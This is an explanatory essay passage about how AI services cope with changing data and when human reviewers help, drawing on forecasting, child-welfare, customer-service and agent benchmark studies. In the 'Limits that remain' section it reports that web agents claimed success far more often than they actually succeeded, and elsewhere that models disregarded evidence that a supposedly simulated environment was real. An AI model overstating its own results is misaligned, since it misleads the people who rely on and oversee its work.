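A fraud model trained on one shop's payments can draw only on that shop's history. A general-purpose model's training data include accounts of floods, blackouts and many kinds of fraud, so they may already cover a situation the service has never encountered. Weather models benefited similarly when they forecast Dubai's record rain based on heavier storms elsewhere.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) give evidence of how quickly general-purpose models have improved. They wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one of the models they tried in mid-2026 had answered wrongly at least once. By November, the five best models, all released after the questions were complete, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People working without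 tools attempted a quarter of the questions and got 90.8% of those right.

### New information in the prompt

A narrow model trained under state Z<sub>0</sub> keeps applying its estimate of P(Y | X, Z<sub>0</sub>) until it is retrained. A general-purpose model's answer also depends on the rest of the prompt, known as the context. If C is the context, the model in effect estimates

P(Y | X, C)

If C contains information about the current state Z<sub>t</sub>, the estimate can change while the model's parameters stay the same. That information may be an instruction, such as a new refund rule, or a few recent cases with their true outcomes. In retrieval, the service searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

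The effect of the context depends on how strongly training favours the old answer. In the earlier fraud example, the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent fell from 80% to 10%. Suppose the prompt lists 20 recent flagged payments, two of them fraudulent, and the model averages these with its past experience. If that experience counts as 10 payments, eight of them fraudulent, the new estimate is (8 + 2) / (10 + 20), or 33%. If it counts as 1,000 payments, 800 of them fraudulent, the estimate is (800 + 2) / (1,000 + 20), or 79%, and the new cases make almost no difference. Language models don't do this exact calculation, but they can also stick to an old answer despite new evidence.

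Retrieval can greatly improve accuracy. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed after their training cutoff, the date when their training data end. Excluding questions it declined to answer, GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, answered 23.3% of open questions correctly without search and 93.5% with live web search. Search also raised the accuracy of seven model configurations by 27 to 42 percentage points when they had to judge whether a claim was true.

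An AI can also update a service's instructions. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), an AI "builder" read a simulated company's documents, created a customer-support agent, and updated it as the company's policies changed over six stages. Nobody retrained the model behind the agent or edited its instructions by hand.

In a simulated airline with more than 10,000 documents, agents did worse on support requests that depended on a changed rule than on those that depended on an entirely new one. The gap was 3 to 7 percentage points when the builder had condensed the documents into notes or other compact forms, and 11 to 13 points when the agent searched the original documents. Devanathan and colleagues attribute the larger gap to old rules that remained in the documents alongside the current ones.

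### Agents that investigate

A narrow classifier has to answer from the input it receives, but an agent can look for the cause of a problem and try something else. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that an agent could solve. Without telling the agent, they changed the environment so that its usual approach failed, for example by making a folder read-only.

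GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, solved 88.8% of the original tasks in one set and 79.7% of the altered ones. In a second set, its score fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. A higher score on the original tasks did not reliably mean a smaller drop. In the second set, two models with lower original scores dropped less than GPT-5.5, and four dropped more. The average for all seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The researchers kept only changes that made a known solution fail, so these figures don't show how often ordinary changes defeat agents.

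Describing the change in the prompt recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. However, the agents had often detected the change without help. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Training a small model on both ordinary and altered tasks raised its success rate on unseen altered tasks from 11.1% to 27.6%, with almost no loss on the ordinary tasks.

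### Outdated facts

A model's knowledge does not stop abruptly at its training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, and that the date a developer declares can differ from the measured one by months or years. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy declined steadily for newer medical guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The paper suggests that this is because newer guidelines appear less often in the training data. If so, a model can handle a recent change as poorly as a rare input, even if the change happened before the cutoff.

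Models can be confident about outdated facts, so a service that saves time by searching only when its model is uncertain can miss them. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), measures of uncertainty and consistency were little better than chance at identifying outdated answers. A detector trained on the models' internal activity did much better, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.93. The models tested were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

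Searching doesn't guarantee a current answer either. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, but Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

In live use, Luna answered 53.6% of the time from the short extracts in search results, without opening a page. Across all the models in a controlled test, answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Putting the right page into the prompt reduced one model's errors on outdated sports claims from 14 in 50 to none, but a smaller model still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims even with the page in its prompt.

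The quality of the source also matters. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested two older models on 115 questions about law from after their cutoffs. The models scored 0.25 to 0.67 with web search and 0.78 to 0.88 with a curated collection of laws. A service that depends on such a collection stays accurate only if a person or an automatic process keeps the collection up to date.

### Changes during a task

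Information can also go out of date while an agent is working. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding agents by saving their progress partway through a task and continuing twice from the same point. Only one of the two continuations included a change, such as a colleague's edit or a new requirement. All 17 agents did worse after a change. The best agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones.

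To succeed, an agent had to finish the task, preserve any work that was still valid and base its conclusions on current evidence. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 39 original tests but failed because it had removed a feature a colleague had just added.

None of the 17 agents earned any credit when a tool or login session changed, or when evidence referred to an earlier state of the work. Each agent had 90 scheduled trials of each kind of change. These zeros may reflect a shared weakness, or the checks may have been too demanding. Results from human programmers on the same tasks would help settle this.

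Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested whether agents recheck information before acting on it. In one task, the location of a clinic appointment changed after Claude Opus 5 had seen it but before the model confirmed the booking. Out of 16 attempts in each condition, the model succeeded in none without help, two with a reminder and a link to the original page, and 15 when the confirmation page showed the new location.

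In an insurance task, however, the same model rechecked a changed policy without a reminder and succeeded in all ten attempts. It could recheck, then, but did not do so reliably across tasks. A person who had read the clinic's location a minute earlier might not have rechecked it either.

Models can also discount evidence that conflicts with their instructions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes tests whose instructions wrongly said the environment was simulated. Models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was real. Fresh copies of one model, shown the same evidence without the earlier steps, were much more likely to interpret it correctly. The context that can help a model adapt can also keep it committed to a false assumption.

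Even cosmetic changes can make agents less consistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), such changes lowered a Claude agent's success rate on single attempts from 70.2% to 67.5%. The share of tasks it completed in all three attempts fell further, from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Some of these failures have remedies that need no human help during use. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) found that an automatic repair step could recover from failures caused by renamed fields and outdated tool descriptions, without retraining the model. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt websites in six versions based on designs from different eras. Training on examples from several versions raised one small model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%.

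### Long-running deployments

A service that runs for months will eventually meet cases that its instructions don't cover. Devanathan and colleagues simulated this by deleting the rule about which team handled exports of audit logs. The agent should then have left the team field unchanged or passed the case to a person. The agents created by six of the seven builders failed every such case by sending the requests to a team named only in a retired note. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, so this is evidence about only one model.

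Old rules can also accumulate. In airline cases where an agent had every rule it needed, its success rate fell from about 70% to about a third when it also held six or more outdated versions. Rules that change often may also be harder to apply, which could explain some of the drop.

Agents that keep notes on their own work face a similar problem. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's saved notes on how to use a tool become invalid when the tool's interface changes, and that few systems check for this.

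Researchers are now building tests for such cases. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) studies "silent" changes, which come with no error alert, version number or list of updates. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) uses 18 simulated environments whose rules, tools or resources change partway through a series of tasks. In one, a cinema changes which checkout channels it accepts. These tests are still much shorter than a real deployment. The standard silent-change test has six episodes, with the change after the third.

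### Consistency on easy questions

An occasional error matters more when nobody is there to catch it, so Kelly and colleagues measured consistency as well as accuracy. They grouped their questions into sets of four, an original and three close variants, and asked each question repeatedly. The last column of the table shows how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each question in a set four times.

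| Model | One try at a question | Four tries at a question | All 16 tries at a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The average in the last column is 86%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly, it would pass only about 70% of the sets. It passed 92.4% because it got nearly the same questions wrong every time, so asking it again would correct few of its errors. A second model might not help either, since models often failed on the same question. In one set, 15 of the 18 models tested had trouble with the same variant.

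About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, and more reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for full sets of mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% with low reasoning effort to 97.5% with high effort. On image questions, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a detail that had changed. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. This resembles applying an old rule after concept drift, except that the prompt contained the information needed to answer correctly.

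Four different people attempted each original question, and all four were right on 63% of them, even though the researchers had removed any question that fewer than three people got right. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries. Four people answering once each are not the same as one person answering four times, but the comparison gives no reason to expect a person to be more consistent than the model. The questions were chosen because models had failed on them, so the results probably overstate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

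### Limits that remain

Some of the problems in earlier sections came from narrow models' fixed inputs and limited experience. A more capable fraud model that saw only payment records would still miss a change that didn't show up in them. But an agent could read a report about a new kind of fraud or ask customers whether they made a payment. Part of the hidden state would then become an input, and the customers' answers could serve as labels.

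This works only if the information exists and the agent can get it. An agent's judgement of its own work is a poor substitute for true outcomes. In *WebPageBench* (2026), web agents reported success far more often than they succeeded according to the websites' records.

A more capable model can't make outcomes arrive sooner. A general-purpose model assessing a loan could take account of news about rising unemployment, but its assessment would still be a forecast, and the lender would have to wait to find out whether it was right.

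The same applies to outcomes that a service's own decisions prevent. A general-purpose model might avoid the retrained hospital model's mistake by inferring that treatment had lowered the patients' risk, but it still wouldn't have data on what would have happened to them without treatment.

An agent's notes can also create a feedback loop. Suppose an agent notes that a tool doesn't work and stops using it. If someone repairs the tool the next day, the agent will never find out, because it no longer tries the tool. By contrast, an agent that wrongly notes that a tool works will discover the mistake the next time it uses the tool. A developer could set the agent to retry abandoned tools occasionally, accepting some failed attempts, much as a lender can approve a few applicants it would normally reject.

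## What do people add when the data change?

People can know things that a service has no input for, such as a customer's plan to close a factory or a fault in a database. They can use that knowledge to correct individual predictions, or to change the model and the data it receives. But they also see exceptions where there are none and make good predictions worse. Only some studies of these interventions compare the results with what the AI would have done alone.

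### Broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, and they are so rare that past data would hardly help. Anyone who knows what a broken leg is can work out without such data that the professor will probably stay at home.

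Meehl did not think this gave people a general licence to overrule formulas. A broken leg is easy to verify and has an obvious effect, but most of the exceptions people claim to see are hard to verify and have unclear effects. In a 1989 article, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct.

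Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and ten of its 100 errors are broken legs. A reviewer who reverses only those ten raises the total to 910. A reviewer who also mistakes 40 ordinary cases for broken legs and reverses them will fix about four more errors but spoil about 36 correct answers, so the total falls to 878. About 12 such extra reversals are enough to cancel the gain from the ten real broken legs. To improve on the formula, a reviewer has to pick out cases in which it is more likely to be wrong than right.

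### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates for most families from administrative records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

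After the launch, database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's real history. This changed the model's inputs even though the families had not changed, and some of the displayed scores were wrong, usually only slightly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the screeners' decisions with the scores they should have seen.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest they were right, since caseworkers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

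The fault also wrongly triggered the approval rule for some families. Screeners investigated 57% of these cases, compared with 66% of all cases that triggered the rule, so they resisted some of the wrong flags. A follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), counted only 41 such cases. Based on its estimates, the flag may have led to some needless investigations, but the sample is too small to be sure.

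The screeners could have made the same decisions by ignoring the score, without noticing it was wrong, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the correct records. Before the tool existed, the share of cases they investigated already rose with the score the model would have given, with a correlation of 0.90. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

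The fault also did not affect families at random. Those whose displayed scores were too low were more likely to need services than other investigated families with the same corrected score. The screeners may therefore have been responding to dangers that even a correct score would have missed, which is still useful but different from detecting a computing error.

A simple program could have found the error by comparing the share of zeros in the live inputs with the share in the stored records, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did afterwards. The screeners saw the score but not its inputs, so they had little chance of working out the cause. But they did limit the damage from a fault that nobody had thought to check for. They could do this partly because many had learned the job before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well.

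The follow-up also compares screeners with pure AI, but only on disparities between groups. If the tool had decided alone, using the displayed scores and the same overall investigation rate, it would have investigated 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. Screeners using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap was 9 percentage points instead of 15. This doesn't show which decisions were more accurate, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that screeners closed.

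Discretion also makes decisions depend on which screener takes the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that the county's senior screeners investigated more often than junior ones when the cases and displayed scores were alike. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's Department of Human Services, confirms that screeners and their supervisors may still depart from the score for any case.

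### Which forecast adjustments help?

Sales forecasting offers a more direct test of Meehl's warning. Many companies use a program to forecast demand for each product, and planners then adjust some of the forecasts by hand. If a company keeps both versions, researchers can compare the program alone with the program plus planners for the same products and period.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied planners' adjustments using more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

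*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), gives separate results for three manufacturers and a retailer. The table shows the median error, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that planners chose to adjust. The last column shows the error from using the previous period's sales as the forecast.

| | Program alone | After adjustment | Previous period's sales |
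|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 14.7% |

The retailer's planners doubled the typical error when they raised a forecast. Sales exceeded the program's forecast only 36% of the time when the increase was smaller than the median, and 61% of the time when it was larger. The planners were therefore right about the direction of the smaller increases less often than chance. Fildes and colleagues treat the size of an adjustment as a rough sign of how reliable the planners thought their information was. On that reading, the large adjustments are more like real broken-leg cases, where people have important information that the program lacks.

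The manufacturers' planners reduced the median error both when they raised forecasts and when they lowered them, but they also made some bad mistakes. When they raised forecasts, the mean error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%, even after the researchers removed the most extreme values. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism. They also checked whether planners had expected the right event a month too early, but this doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because 43% of the increases that followed an adjustment in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction.

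The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, far too many to be rare exceptions. Some of this work probably made up for a weak program. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than either the program or the planners, so a better automatic forecast could have replaced much of the planners' effort. The comparison is slightly unfair to the planners, because they had only provisional figures for the latest week. At the manufacturers, the planners comfortably beat that simple rule. An easier improvement there would have been a program that blocked small upward adjustments and allowed the rest.

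These results come from simple statistical programs, and planners have done no better since then. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically reduced bias and improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a large field experiment in retail forecasting by Revilla and colleagues. AI alone did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast was for the near future, while people improved forecasts in stable conditions and over longer periods. Perhaps people mistake noise for a signal when sales fluctuate. The result doesn't settle whether people would notice a lasting change in the data-generating process sooner than AI, because uncertainty can be high without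 such a change.

Chakravorti and colleagues tested a different way of combining people and AI. They trained software traders on the results of 402 attempts to repeat published experiments. The traders then bet, either among themselves or alongside researchers, on whether further attempts would succeed, and the market price served as the forecast. The mixed markets matched or beat the software-only markets in most fields, but not in marketing or education.

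If people mainly made up for missing examples, they should have helped most in fields that were rare in the training data. Psychology supplied 252 of the 402 training examples and education supplied five, yet education was one of the two exceptions. The experiment had only five test cases per field, so this could easily be chance.

### Taking over from a customer service agent

People can also take over a case that the AI has started to handle badly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to work as before or to supervise an AI agent that answered standardised requests. The supervisors still handled the more complicated chats themselves.

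A monitoring program passed a chat to the supervisor when a request was beyond the agent's abilities (a "technical escalation") or when the customer seemed frustrated (an "emotional escalation"). Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. Customers gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating |
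|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer, but uncertain | 0.52 lower |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Wang and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, so their figures differ somewhat from those in the table.

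After a technical escalation, supervisors fully made up for the agent's failure, although the chat took longer. They did much worse after emotional escalations, which tended to come late in the chat, when customers were already annoyed. Supervisors put less effort into these chats, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and were less active in proposing solutions. As with Waymo's remote staff during the blackout, having people available was not enough if their help came late.

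Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential, which is plausible, but their experiment randomly assigned workers, not the timing of their interventions. They matched each chat to a similar one on twelve characteristics, such as the customer's history and the type of request, but could not match on how annoyed the customer would become. Emotional escalations are by definition chats that upset someone, whereas the matched chats include many satisfied customers. Some of the upset customers might have given a person a low rating too, so the difference of 0.93 probably overstates the harm done by late intervention.

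The chats that the agent finished alone are the closest thing to a pure AI comparison. The agent took about half as long as people did, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated it much lower. Weighted by the number of chats, these account for roughly two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, even though the problems were apparently solved. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the agent's style.

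The experiment can't show how much the supervisors improved the failing chats, because no group of customers had to continue with a failing agent. The monitoring program raised 81% of the escalations and people raised the rest, so a program that recognised frustration earlier might achieve much of what watchful supervisors did. People were needed mainly to solve the problem after it was detected. That need has probably shrunk since 2024, when the agent could not handle 44% of the chats that the company had picked as suitable for it.

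Customers rated the chats that supervisors handled themselves slightly higher, by 0.09 points, apparently because the supervisors switched between conversations less often. Across all chats, the new arrangement was about 3% faster than people working alone and made no clear difference to ratings or repeat contacts.

### Auditing the algorithm and changing its data

The mix of requests on Taobao stayed much the same throughout the experiment, so the supervisors had to deal with difficult cases but not with changing data. When the data do change, correcting one case at a time doesn't change the model, so it repeats the same error in the next case. In the maritime trade organisation that Grønsund and Aanestad followed for two years, people worked on the algorithm itself. The organisation had to create new roles for this and redistribute its existing expertise.

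Part of the work was auditing the algorithm's output against a ground truth, a set of answers that staff could rely on. The number of cases staff need to check depends on how small a decline the owner wants to catch. A sudden collapse like the one in the earlier fraud example shows up in about 20 cases, but a modest decline takes hundreds. Suppose a service's error rate rises from 5% to 10%. If staff check 100 cases and raise an alarm at ten or more errors, they have a 55% chance of catching the rise and a 3% chance of a false alarm. If they check 500 cases and raise an alarm at 35 or more, the chance of catching it is 99%, with about the same risk of a false alarm.

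Staff also altered the algorithm and the system that collected its data. Collecting different data can prevent errors that would recur after retraining. In the earlier example of a model that predicts recovery from treatment alone, the recovery rate fell when doctors began to treat more severe cases. A retrained model would eventually learn the new rate, but it would be wrong again as soon as the mix of patients changed. If someone noticed that severity, the latent variable, was missing and had the hospital record it, the model could use it as an input and make separate predictions for mild and severe cases, which would stay correct whatever the mix.

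Grønsund and Aanestad argue that this kind of human involvement helps ensure that an algorithm keeps meeting the organisation's needs as the environment changes. Their research is a case study of one organisation, so it describes the work but doesn't measure how much worse the algorithm would have performed unattended.

Automation could take over some of this work. Once a ground truth exists, a program can compare the outputs with it every day and raise an alarm when they differ too much. If the true outcomes become known on their own, as they do for weather forecasts, nobody has to produce the ground truth. Deciding to measure something new is harder to automate, because the existing data contain no record of what is missing. A general-purpose agent could suggest candidates, but someone would usually have to arrange for the hospital or the ships to supply the data.

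### Experts who learn along with the model

A person who supplies labels can fall behind too. Suppose an investigator labels messages from an online forum as drug dealing or harmless chat, and the dealers adopt a new code word. An investigator who doesn't know the word will mislabel messages that use it, and retraining on those labels will teach the model the same mistake.

*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni et al., 2023) presents Fusion, a system designed to help experts and a model learn from each other. They repeatedly classify messages, exchange feedback and adjust their understanding of the categories. In the code-word example, the model might show the investigator a group of messages that use an ordinary word in odd ways. The investigator could work out what the word means, label the messages accordingly and look for other signs of the same dealers. The model would contribute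 its ability to search far more messages than a person can read, and the investigator would contribute knowledge of how dealers operate.

Te'eni and colleagues developed Fusion with experts in two case studies of cybersecurity forums, one on drug trafficking and one on hacker attacks. They then ran two experiments to measure how both the people and the model learned over eight cycles. Evidence that both learned would support the design, but it would not show that a model without experts falls behind when the language changes. Testing that would require changing the language partway through and comparing Fusion with a model that keeps retraining without experts.

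A purely automatic alternative is harder to find here than in sales forecasting. Sales figures arrive automatically, but no later event reveals what most forum messages meant. A general-purpose language model could now label many of the messages much more cheaply than an expert. But if a code word was newer than its training data, the model would have the same trouble as the uninformed investigator, unless it could infer the meaning from context or find an explanation elsewhere.

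### Telling the service what has changed

Sometimes a service can detect a change but can't tell what kind of change it is. Knowledge drift is a version of this problem that affects services with a hierarchy of concepts, in which a poodle, for example, is a kind of dog. Concepts can appear or vanish, the examples that belong to a concept can change, and so can the relations between concepts. These changes can look similar in the data but require different updates.

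A phone assistant might sort messages under headings such as "work" and "climbing club". One month, all the messages from the club start to belong under "work" as well. The user's employer may have taken over the club, in which case the assistant should treat the club as part of work from now on. Or the club and the employer may be organising one event together, in which case the overlap will soon end. The assistant has the same messages in both cases, but the right headings for next month's messages will differ.

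The user knows the answer and can give it in a few seconds, while working it out from labelled messages could take much longer. If the event alone would make half of the club's messages about work, five in a row would be about work by chance only 3% of the time, so five such messages are fairly strong evidence of a permanent link. If the event alone would make 90% of them about work, the assistant would need 29 in a row to be similarly confident. The user may also have to label those messages, which can be much more work than answering one good question.

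A service can use this knowledge without relying on the user to notice the drift. A program monitors the data and, when it detects a change, asks the user what kind of change has occurred, then updates the model to match. In simulations with artificial and realistic data, a handful of questions was often enough to improve predictions substantially. Answering them takes the user much less work than reviewing every output. However, simulations can't show how often real users would know the answers or reply.

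The same approach could help the music streaming service in Leest and colleagues' simulations, where assuming the wrong cause for a fall in recorded activity was worse than assuming no change. An engineer who knew that a fault had filled some records with zeros could have identified the correct cause.

Here too, a program may be able to replace the person. It could use a log of failures in the data pipeline to identify the faulty records, and the phone assistant might find an announcement about the climbing club in the user's email. Asking a person makes most sense when only a person knows the answer, or when connecting the service to the right records would take more work than answering an occasional question.

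## When does keeping people involved fail to help?

Adding people to a service can make it perform worse than the AI alone. This tends to happen when the AI makes better decisions than people do, but people have the final say and can't tell which of its answers are wrong. People can also receive more cases than they can review, lose skills they no longer practise, or give a model inconsistent feedback. Few studies have tested for these problems on data that have changed, where people's accuracy may fall too.

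### Combinations against the better of the two

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
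| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people with AI got 69%. When people in the same study identified birds in photographs, they got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people with AI got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

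In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was slightly positive, but this could be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not test distribution shift as a factor, but the last two rows suggest when a shift would matter. If a model's accuracy drops from 95% to 85% and its reviewers are right 75% of the time, the AI is still more accurate, and letting the reviewers overrule it will probably do harm. People become more likely to help once the AI's accuracy falls below theirs.

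### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

One reply to this problem is to escalate only the doubtful cases. The gain over the AI alone is then

gain = r × (h − a)

where r is the share of cases passed to people, h is people's accuracy on those cases and a is the AI's accuracy on the same cases. People can be worse than the AI overall and still add something, as long as they are better on the doubtful cases.

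In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI and a group of online workers check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. Those sentences were 14.6% of the total, so using the workers' votes for them raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points (0.146 × 10.8). They chose a confidence threshold that did well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

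Two later studies covered a wider range of tasks and found smaller gains from involving people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on science, long documents, facts and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents.

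| Study | People alone | AI alone | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average 0.3 points below the better of the two |

In the study by Xu and colleagues, people did worse than the AI on the questions where the AI was least confident, getting 28.4% right compared with its 37.7%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to where human help was needed. On the deception questions, confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The study was too small to establish whether the gain of 0.4 points was real. Its participants were members of the public rather than experts, and its AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have surpassed.

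Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a router that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. The real routers scored far lower. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, even choosing the best routing rule for each with hindsight gave a slightly worse average result than using the better source, people or the AI, for everything. The researchers had selected tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, which left people more errors to correct than they would find in many live services.

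Combining independent answers means nobody has to know in advance who is right. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of errors, which partly cancel out. But a person still has to diagnose every case, so the method saves no labour.

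None of these studies changed the data partway through to see whether people or AI adapted better. Shi and colleagues came closest by keeping two of their eight datasets out of the routers' training. That shows how well a routing rule works on unfamiliar tasks, but not whether people notice before an AI does that an old rule has stopped working.

### Do people notice that a model has left familiar ground?

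Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on shifted data. They trained models on one kind of case, such as older defendants, and tested them on both that kind and another, such as younger defendants. In two tasks, participants used court records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 online participants, some of whom worked without AI. The table shows the accuracy of people and AI working separately.

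| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, shifted cases | AI, shifted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR data) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Defendants (COMPAS data) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The shift to unfamiliar cases lowered people's accuracy in both court tasks, though it lowered the AI's more. Most studies of model decay don't compare people and AI in this way. With the AI's help, participants did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but participants never did significantly better than the AI.

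In the court tasks, participants agreed with the AI less often on shifted cases, including when it was wrong, which suggests that they sensed some of its errors. In the profession task, they agreed with it more often on shifted cases. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You’d Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, also found that people relied on a model more when the data were unfamiliar. A service therefore can't count on its reviewers to become more sceptical when its data change.

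Better explanations do not always fix this problem. Liu and colleagues let some participants change a case's details and see how the prediction changed. These participants found the AI's help more useful but were no more accurate. In the court tasks, they were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race.

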